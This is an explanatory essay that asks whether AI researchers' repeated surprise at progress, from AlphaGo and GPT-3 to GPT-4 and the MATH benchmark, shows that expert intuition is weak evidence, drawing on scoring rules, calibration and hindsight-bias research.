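# Machine learning researchers' surprise at AI progress as a test of expert intuition

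## What is being tested, and the terms needed

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from examples, have often said that new AI systems surprised them. In 2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The best score by the end of that month was about 50%. Steinhardt (2022), the machine learning professor who had commissioned the forecast, gave both figures in *AI forecasting one year in* and added that the forecasters had still done better than he had.

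*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study whose text was drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, notes that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The study uses the term to mean, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. It cites a large survey of AI researchers that gives 2047 as the median date for a similar milestone. The early dates sound wrong to many specialists. Whether that reaction should count as evidence depends on how well the same sense of what is plausible has predicted AI progress in the past.

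### Language models, training and scaling

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. To write a reply, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation happens in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

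Training sets the weights. The network starts out useless. It makes predictions on examples, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a first stage called pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material or reward the outputs they want.

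Developers choose a machine learning system's training data, the size of its network and the amount of computation used to train it, but they do not program its abilities directly. They find out what it can do by testing it after training, so the results can surprise them.

Minerva, the system behind the 50% score, is a good example. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made by further training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. PaLM had solved 8.8% of the problems on the same test. Minerva, which was no larger, solved 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem.

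Scaling is the other way to improve a model: more parameters, more data, more computation. Its appeal to forecasters comes from a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured. They tracked the loss, which is a score for bad prediction. If a model gave the fragment that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −log p, and the average over a large body of text is the model's loss. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In the general form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses, the relation can be written

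L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

where C is the model size, the data or the computation, L∞ is a floor that no amount of C gets below, k is a constant, and α sets how fast the returns come. Doubling C multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 2^(−α). If α is 0.07, say, that factor is about 0.95. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from each doubling of model or data size at only a few percent, so large improvements need enormous multiples.

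The curve has two limits. First, it is fitted to a measured range, and its slope differs between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Second, it describes loss, so forecasters cannot use it to read off when a model will pass a law exam or solve a geometry problem. Bengio and colleagues note that particular capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They also report that since the start of 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models bigger. A forecaster who watches only model size will now miss much of what improves performance.

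### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The one in the opening case is MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled from American high-school competitions (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). It has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has one final answer, and a program checks whether the model's final answer matches it. The best model in the original paper scored 6.9%.

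A score of 50% therefore means that half of the final answers matched the key under one particular procedure, and the choice of procedure can affect the score considerably. Minerva's score rose from 33.6% to 50.3%, with the same weights, when Lewkowycz and colleagues let it produce 64 solutions to each problem and counted the most common final answer. Only the final answer was scored, so a wrong derivation that reached the right number earned full credit.

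Comparisons with people need the same care. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 of the problems each, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These results show that the problems are hard, but six people are far too few to estimate human performance to within ten points.

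Scores can also make a system look better than it is. If the test questions were in its training data, it may have memorised the answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that good results on controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. So a person can be badly wrong about a benchmark score but roughly right about what the systems are useful for. Still, everyone can agree afterwards on what the score was. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked for the top score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

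### Who judges, and in what form

Three groups of people appear in the record. Machine learning researchers build and study the systems. Experts in other fields, such as mathematicians, biologists and economists, know the work a system is supposed to do but may know little about how the system does it. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction, usually on geopolitical questions. They typically know less about the subject than the other two groups, but more about how to turn scattered evidence into a probability. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts, provided the question was well specified.

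Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, loosely calls the people who made the 13% forecast superforecasters. Steinhardt uses the safer description "professional forecasters", meaning people who make money by predicting accurately. They were not machine learning researchers, and Steinhardt had no advance predictions from researchers to compare with theirs. He believes the typical researcher would have done even worse, but he bases this on his own case and on conversations. The opening example is therefore only indirect evidence about researchers.

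Groups can also seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will arrive and the second is predicting when its consequences will follow.

The form of a judgement matters as much as who makes it. For example, people gave three kinds of answer to the question of how well AI systems would do on MATH in the years after 2021.

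*Expert intuition* is a specialist's quick judgement of what is plausible, made without an explicit model or calculation. Steinhardt recalls that when his group released the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what machine learning could do. He had been somewhat worried about that himself. The remark was clearly pessimistic, but nobody can score it because it included no date or probability.

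An *elicited forecast* is a judgement that somebody writes down in advance as a probability, a number or a date, so that its error can be measured later. Steinhardt hired forecasters through Hypermind, a prediction platform. Their central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, with a spread of probabilities around it, and they also gave estimates for the three following years. The platform's payment rule rewarded them for stating probabilities that matched their beliefs.

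A *trend extrapolation* extends a measured line beyond the data. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that models would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH if accuracy kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Their scores give roughly the same figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4% for a model with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% for one with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. They called scaling that far impractical and concluded that real progress would need new algorithms.

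Minerva passed 40% about a year later with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters, about 23 powers of ten fewer than the estimate. The extrapolation was a fair description of one method, but it was conditional on methods staying the same, and they changed. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that asking their models to write out a solution before answering reduced accuracy, whereas Minerva normally wrote out its solutions.

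All three answers leaned too low, but only the elicited forecast can be scored against what happened, so most of the usable evidence takes that form. Such forecasts are indirect evidence about intuition. A forecaster may get a number from a gut feeling, a trend line, the history of similar tests or some combination of these, and the number alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### The Moorean reply

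In arguments about AI, people mostly use expert intuition as a reason to reject someone else's conclusion. Suppose someone argues that computation for training will keep growing at its recent pace, that more computation will keep producing more capable systems, and that at that pace systems will be able to do most human work within a few years. A researcher who cannot say which step is wrong may still answer that the conclusion is absurd, so one of the steps must be wrong.

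This is a Moorean reply, in which someone rejects an argument because its conclusion seems less credible than the denial of one of its premises. It is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by saying he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments.

There is nothing illegitimate about the move. If premises A and B together entail a conclusion C, then C is at least as probable as A and B jointly:

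P(A and B) ≤ P(C)

Someone who gives C a probability of 5% must give the premises a joint probability of at most 5%, however reasonable each premise looks alone. How much weight the 5% deserves then depends on where it came from. Moore was confident that he had hands because he could see and use them. A researcher's confidence that no system will do most human work within a few years comes from experience with earlier, weaker systems, which may or may not be a good guide.

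Researchers' feeling that a development is implausible is evidence against it only if they feel this more often about developments that don't happen than about those that do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outcome has a 30% chance before anyone consults a researcher. If researchers find 90% of the things that never happen implausible, and 30% of the things that do, their disbelief should lower the chance to about 12%. If they instead find 80% of the things that do happen implausible, it should lower the chance only to about 28%, so asking them would add little.

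The 2021 case shows how the reply can go wrong. The Hypermind forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they went so high, because the best model then scored 6.9%. Someone who shared his surprise could have concluded that the forecasters had made a mistake, but a model reached that score three years earlier than they expected.

One case proves very little. People talk about surprises, but they rarely record the many times a researcher correctly dismissed a bold claim. A list of surprises, however long, therefore gives only one of the two rates in the calculation above.

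### The argument in short

Put as briefly as possible, the argument at issue is this:

1. Machine learning researchers' sense of what is plausible has failed on recent AI systems.
2. So that sense is weak evidence about what later systems will be able to do.

If the conclusion is right, a Moorean reply that rests on researchers' intuition is much weaker, and the argument it was meant to defeat has to be judged on its premises, which may still be false. An expert's disbelief would then be a poor reason to reject a prediction, though it wouldn't be a reason to accept the prediction either.

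The record may not support the argument, if researchers were less surprised than they now say or if their errors ran in both directions. The explanation may be wrong, if the jumps that surprised them were artefacts of how people measured progress or if the misses came from a cause that has since gone away. The inference may also fail, because people learn from their mistakes, and researchers whose judgement was poor in 2021 may judge a frontier system, one of the most capable of its date, much better several years later. The following sections cover the record, the explanation and the inference in that order.

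## How to tell a surprise from a bad forecast

Someone who gives rain a 10% chance on each of a hundred days should expect about ten wet days. Each wet day is a surprise, but ten of them don't show that the forecasts were bad, while thirty would. So before we count researchers' surprises as evidence against their judgement, we need to know how large the surprises were and whether there were more of them than good judgement would produce.

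### Measuring a surprise

The size of a surprise depends on the probability p that a person gave the outcome beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured here in bits. An outcome given a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, one given 10% carries 3.3 bits, and one given 2% carries 5.6 bits, about as surprising as five or six heads in a row from a fair coin. An outcome that someone called impossible carries infinite surprise. The same formula gives a language model's loss, but here it is applied to a person's forecasts.

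The average of this quantity over many forecasts is the logarithmic score, and lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The score is strictly proper, so forecasters do best on average by stating exactly what they believe. If a researcher believes an event has a 10% chance and states 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. The penalty rises to 0.59 bits if she says 2% to sound confident, and to 1 bit if she says 50% to be cautious.

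The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Higher scores are worse. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.96. These Brier scores are close, but the two forecasts' logarithmic scores differ by 2.3 bits. That difference matters when we measure how badly people missed rare, large advances.

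For a forecast of a number, such as a test score, statisticians replace p with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual number. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) identifies the logarithmic score as the only strictly proper rule that is local. A local rule depends only on the forecast at the actual outcome, so probability placed on nearby numbers doesn't improve the score. The continuous ranked probability score does give credit for near misses. It in effect adds up the Brier scores for every threshold that the number might have passed.

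### Calibration and credible intervals

A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen, about 70% of those they give a 70% chance happen, and so on. People are often poorly calibrated. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people online to guess strangers' weights from photographs and to estimate the chance that each guess was within ten pounds. Their average estimate was 66%, but only 36% of their guesses were that close.

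A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on a tenth of days, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes the usual aim as making forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A credible interval is a range that a forecaster believes contains the answer with a stated probability. About nine in ten answers should fall inside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals. One answer outside its interval is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 65% chance of at least one such miss over ten independent questions.

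A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. If Ann gave it 2% and Ben gave it 20%, Ben's logarithmic score is 3.3 bits better than Ann's when it happens. But Ben may give 20% to many other events. Each time he and Ann give those same probabilities and the event doesn't happen, he loses about 0.3 bits to her, so twelve such cases erase his lead. Anyone who hears only about the event that happened will think Ben is the better forecaster.

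### When ten surprises are one

Suppose that a researcher gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and four of them happen. She should have expected one. If the events are independent, the probability of four or more is

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(10−k), summing over k = 0 to 3

which comes to about 1.3%. That looks like good evidence that her probabilities were too low.

Now suppose that one common cause drives all ten events, so that they all happen or none does. The probability of four or more is then 10%, the probability of the cause, and the case against her is much weaker. Exactly four could never happen with a cause that strong, but they could with a weaker one. Suppose a new training method has a 20% chance of arriving, and each event independently has a 50% chance of happening if it arrives and no chance otherwise. Each event still has a 10% chance overall, but the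 probability of four or more is about 17%.

The same correction applies when we measure surprise in bits. If all ten events happen and we treat them as independent, the surprises add up to 33 bits, or a probability of one in ten billion. If one cause drove them all, the total is 3.3 bits, or one in ten.

Scores on different AI benchmarks can share a cause, because developers run the same model on many tests. A better training method can raise its scores in mathematics, programming and law at once. In the forecasting contest that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, two of the first four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 5% of the time. But both misses were on tests of language models, the MATH benchmark and the MMLU collection of exam questions, so they may amount to one surprise about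 language models. Similarly, a researcher who was surprised by ten results in the same few years may have made one mistake ten times. Working out how many separate mistakes there were requires estimating how closely the scores move together.

Measurements can share errors too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 selected AI systems and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The record has 16 sources, but its results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources (the reciprocal of the sum of each source's squared share). If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 of its results will be too high. The audit is a single-author preprint on a hand-picked sample, and it does not measure how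 correlated the sources' errors are.

### Reported surprise and hindsight

Most stories about surprised researchers include no recorded forecast. A researcher who says a system astonished him may have given its success a 1% or a 30% chance beforehand, or he may never have considered the question and so made no forecast that could be wrong.

Felt surprise is also a poor substitute for the missing number. In a second experiment by Moore and Schatz, people who rated themselves more confident felt more surprised when they were wrong. But the width of their 50% credible intervals, which should reflect the same confidence, had almost no relation to how surprised they felt. This may be partly because people find such intervals hard to set. The surprise also did not make them more cautious in the next round.

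Memory is also subject to hindsight bias, which *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. In a classic study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), Israeli students estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They were later asked, without warning, to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two sessions were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart.

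The students' original forecasts had been fairly well calibrated, except for the events they had given no chance, 10% of which they believed had occurred. When they recalled their forecasts, most of these big surprises disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may draw the lesson that they should prepare for 50% events, and will be unprepared for the next 30% event that occurs.

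Hindsight bias can sometimes be corrected. In the experiments reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome put its probability at 59% on average. When the experimenters then asked the same people to judge it as if it hadn't happened yet, their average fell to 49%, close to the foresight judgements in the study as a whole. Careful questioning may recover some of what a researcher used to think, but few of the people who tell these stories have been questioned that way.

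Hindsight bias mostly makes people forget that they were surprised, so a researcher's claim to have seen AI progress coming deserves more suspicion than a claim to have been astonished by it. But some people have a motive to exaggerate their surprise. Roese and Vohs describe people who felt in control of a situation that went badly and who then insist that nobody could have foreseen it, which spares them the blame. A researcher whom critics accuse of failing to warn about a technology has the same motive. Even people who sincerely say an outcome was hard to foresee can misremember what they predicted. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning of them, yet the forecasts they recalled had still drifted towards what happened. We also can't assume that specialists are immune, because Roese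 and Vohs judge the evidence on expertise to be mixed.

### Which cases reach the record

Even perfectly remembered surprises would be a biased sample, because people retell the dramatic ones. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018) had chains of three people retell short stories. The stories stayed about as surprising as the originals, even when the surprising event had changed or dropped out. Participants didn't choose the stories, but earlier work they cite found that people prefer to pass on stories with strong emotions, such as disgust. An anecdote about a stunned researcher can easily outlast any accurate account of what the researcher had expected.

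Judging forecasters only on dramatic cases can reverse their ranking. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, on a scale where the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, anyone who always predicted breakthroughs will look accurate in a history of AI made up of breakthroughs.

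To tell a surprise from a bad forecast, we should group cases by forecast and never by outcome. For example, we can collect every event that researchers gave a 10% chance and count how many happened. If we instead start from events that happened and ask who expected them, even an ideal forecaster can look bad.

Researchers who volunteer a public forecast have usually thought about the question more than their colleagues and may hold bolder views in either direction, so their errors can't be taken as the field's errors. It helps to put the same question to everyone on a list drawn up beforehand, such as the authors at a conference, and to report how many refused.

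The choice of tests can also skew the results, even if the tests themselves have no faults. Benchmark builders look for tasks that current systems fail, since a test that every system passes can't tell them apart. When the MATH benchmark came out, the best score was 93 points short of perfect. Most forecasting questions are about the best score so far, which cannot fall on a fixed test. If researchers' forecasts for such tests were repeatedly too low, that would show that they underestimate progress on tasks that people have turned into benchmarks. They might still expect too much of AI in a hospital or a factory.

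### What a forecaster should beat

A large error can come from poor judgement or from an event that nobody could have expected. One way to help tell which is to compare the forecast with a baseline, a forecast made by a mechanical rule that needs no expertise. A "no change" baseline predicts that the next score will equal the present one, and a "trend continues" baseline extends the recent rate of improvement.

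A forecast of no change from 2021 would have missed the June 2022 MATH score by about 43 points. Steinhardt's forecasters missed it by about 38, so their knowledge helped only a little. Extending the slow rise with model size that Hendrycks and colleagues measured gives roughly 10% for a model of PaLM's size, close to what PaLM scored. The trend did not hold for Minerva, which was the same size as PaLM but used a different method.

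When an expert's forecast and a sensible baseline miss by similar margins, the most likely explanation is a change that past scores did not reveal. The expert may still be at fault for not allowing enough for such changes, especially if they have happened before. If the baseline comes close and the expert's forecast is far off, the expert's judgement made the forecast worse.

An analyst who picks a baseline's scale and starting year after seeing the result can make almost any expert look good or bad. A straight line through percentages will eventually pass 100%, and a different scale can change the comparison. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference on the old test went with about 1.3 points on the new one, but on a log-odds scale the ratio was almost exactly one. The data may also be thin. Only seven of his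 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR measurement, so a trend line relating the two would rest on those seven.

### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test needs a dated probability, such as "a 10% chance that the best score on MATH passes 40% by 30 June 2022". The forecaster has to write it down before the outcome, so that they can't revise it because of hindsight or embarrassment.

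It also needs a clear resolution rule that specifies the version of the test, the deadline and the permitted procedure. Minerva passed 40% only with a vote among many answers, so the question just quoted could resolve either way if it didn't specify the procedure. The deadline matters just as much, because the Minerva result came out on 30 June itself and would have missed a deadline one day earlier.

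The record must include the total number of questions asked, counting those where nothing happened, and note which questions probably share a cause. Four surprises would count against a forecaster who answered ten questions but in favor of one who answered two hundred.

Finally, someone must fix a baseline in advance and state it as probabilities, for instance by giving the trend line a spread based on its past errors. The baseline's average logarithmic score minus the forecasters' average score is the number of bits per question that the forecasters' judgement added. A negative number means that the baseline did better.

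## Researchers' surprise from AlphaGo to GPT-4

The best-known stories of surprised researchers meet almost none of these conditions, but they record what specialists thought machines would not do soon and how the specialists explained themselves afterwards.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes the space of possible games as more than a googol (10^100) times larger than in chess, so a program can't win by searching all of it. Until 2015 the best programs played at amateur level. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, a French researcher who had written one of the strongest, estimated that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top professional.

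In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts that the result became public only on 28 January 2016, when the journal Nature published a paper about it. Guess, writing for a data-industry site, quotes a news report that earlier that January, three months after the match, leading AI experts outside Google still questioned whether a breakthrough could come soon.

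"It happened faster than I thought," Coulom said. David Fotland, who had also written a Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Later in 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, who had been the top-ranked player for the previous two years, according to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017).

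Coulom and Fotland are good witnesses because they knew from their own work how hard the problem was. But "about ten years" doesn't specify a probability. If Coulom meant an even chance of success within ten years, with the same chance each year, he gave a win within two years a probability of about 13%, and the win carried about 3 bits of surprise. If he meant that it would almost certainly take between eight and twelve years, the surprise was far larger.

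Ten years later, humans take a head start against Go programs. In 2026, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz compares in *Go Lives* to one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, surprised people by how many things it could do, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. GPT-3 used more or less the same approach as GPT-2, released the year before, but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI also trained it on much more text (MIT Technology Review, 2021).

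Before these models, developers usually fine-tuned a language model after pre-training, training it further on examples of one task. The GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used few-shot prompting instead. The user gives the model a prompt, which is text to continue, containing a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one. A prompt might pair "sea" with "mer" and "bread" with "pain", and then stop after "milk". A model that continues with "lait" has translated the word into French. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect only that reply.

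Given only prompts like this, GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete the analogies from an American college entrance test, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next fragment of text. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows machine learning closely, began his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* soon after the announcement. In it, he considered this ability to pick up a task from examples more surprising than any gain in knowledge or fluency. He had not expected it. Results from several earlier models had led him to think that the returns to size were starting to shrink, and that models beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and the returns had not shrunk.

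Most researchers seem to have been unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, recalls that most were disappointed because making the model more than 100 times larger had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. Gwern was a partisan, so his account of his opponents may be unfair. Still, the amazement came mainly in July, when OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quoted one of them, a developer and artist, who wrote that it felt "like seeing the future". Users had it produce poems, jokes, press releases and working code. Gwern remarked that the raw scores on standard language tests would not have led anyone to expect this.

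So a researcher could read the model's scores in May without surprise and then be astonished by the model in July. By early 2021, Gwern says, researchers were claiming they had predicted it all along, as we would expect from hindsight bias.

### The dispute of 2020

Gwern used GPT-3 to argue for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. His argument concerns what a model must learn in order to keep improving at prediction.

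A program that guesses text at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from easy regularities, so the rest must come from harder things, such as keeping track of who is dead or knowing that ice cream freezes in a freezer. These matter a lot to a reader but hardly affect the average number of bits. Gwern calculates that always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, would improve a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. He concludes that if the number of bits keeps falling as models grow, they must eventually learn to reason, because no easier way of improving will be left.

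Gwern admitted that he had never found this argument wholly convincing before GPT-3. A model might need more text than exists, or might keep memorising facts without ever learning the harder regularities. The argument also doesn't show which ability will appear at which level of loss. Gwern wrote that he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

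Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that the enthusiasts had mistaken fluency for understanding. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) described six kinds of failure: errors in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, losing track of objects, and lapses into irrelevance. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. In another continuation, it had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit.

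These came from a set of 157 tests listed in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). A colleague ran the tests for Marcus and Davis because OpenAI had not given them access. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those that the game handled well. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed in general, but they show that it failed on questions that most adults would find trivial.

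Marcus and Davis also objected that nobody can rely on GPT-3, because users can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This objection would still apply if any particular failure were fixed. When they gave GPT-3 the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question with a long introduction, it correctly answered that the mixture was safe. An optimist would conclude that the model had the knowledge all along, but Marcus and Davis thought its answers were unreliable because it had learned how words go together and nothing about the world they describe.

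The philosophers who responded that summer raised issues less tied to test scores. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, published on the philosophy site Daily Nous, contains short essays by nine of them and an introduction by Zimmermann, the guest editor. Downes quotes David Chalmers, who wrote that there are "surely many principled limitations" on what language models can do, for example in perception and action. Justin Khoo argued that the speech of such systems does not deserve protection as free expression, a claim about rights that better performance by later models could not disprove.

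Developers can get past Chalmers's limit by adding other parts to a language model. In a later addition to his essay, Gwern describes SayCan, a robot system that used a language model to plan how to fetch a can of Coke and often succeeded. Chalmers's point is still strictly true, since a model that only reads and writes text cannot pick up a can. But it would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast about AI systems.

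### What later models did with the failures

Some of Marcus's examples had already been tested this way. He had published failures of GPT-2, and *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retried some of them on GPT-3, which handled them. The prompt framed the task as continuing a conversation with Stephen Hawking, described as a very smart man who answers questions correctly. The result is evidence against the claim that the model lacked the ability, but it is consistent with the complaint that success depends on the wording.

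In 2022 Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that larger models would fix such mistakes. He took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and ran them on its then-current version. Four answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only failures can detect improvement but never decline. Chance could also explain the result, because the model's answers were partly random. If it had an even chance of getting each prompt right on any attempt, it would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time without having improved.

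Davis and Marcus then reran 80 examples, and the success rate rose from 45% to 50%. The new version gave a sensible answer about the dining table, and its answer about stirring lemonade with a cigarette included the ash left in the glass. It did worse on some other examples. When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, the 2020 version gave the correct answer of seven, but the 2022 version gave five. Davis and Marcus called the overall improvement slight, but with so few tests, the figures are compatible with anything from a small decline to a gain of about 18 points.

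The results for the next model, GPT-4, were clearer. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, posted in 2023, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. A model with an even chance of solving each problem would solve all 15 about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck is an implausible explanation unless the author left out failures. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because Marcus and Davis had put many of their prompts online with explanations of what was wrong with the answers, and GPT-4's training data may have included them.

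Marcus and Alexander disagreed less about the next model than their tone suggested. Marcus offered to bet that, with a day's access to GPT-4, he and Davis would still find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. He claimed that particular mistakes would go away. Marcus agreed, in a passage that SSC Podcast (2022) quotes, that the chance of a right answer on any given example had probably risen between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away.

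Both positions are hard to refute, since success on any finite list of problems wouldn't disprove Marcus's diagnosis, nor would failure on any new list disprove Alexander's optimism. The complaint about wording is more useful because a tester can check it by asking the same question in twenty ways and counting how often the answer changes.

The titles Davis has collected since then in *Reports on Informal Experiments* show how his tests have changed. In 2020 he was testing systems on commonsense stories. His reports from 2023 and 2024 include tests on mathematics and science problems. Those from July 2025 cover 20 handcrafted problems from school and introductory undergraduate mathematics, as well as pictures of objects and bodies with unusual parts. Critics have reason to move on from a test once systems pass it, so the shift fits Alexander's prediction about particular mistakes. It also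 fits Marcus's prediction that there would always be other mistakes.

### Hofstadter and Bengio

The most quoted change of mind came from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist outside machine learning who had long expected slow progress. In a 2023 interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes, he said he had felt it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" appeared. He then described computers improving at translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry, until he felt "a certain kind of terror" about what was coming.

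Hofstadter's old forecast has not failed in the way Coulom's did, because it was about a human-like mind, and people still dispute whether any language model comes close to being one. But he had also expected certain developments to be a long way off, and had taken this as a sign that a human-like mind was far off too. Once they happened, he gave up the forecast. That was reasonable, but it leaves no date or probability to score.

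Yoshua Bengio is a better witness on machine learning because he helped develop the methods behind these systems. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". The grantmaker behind Planned Obsolescence had heard similar things in private from many machine learning academics. Several said that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them even though they had already used the free version of ChatGPT. Their surprise at ChatGPT had not prepared them for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later.

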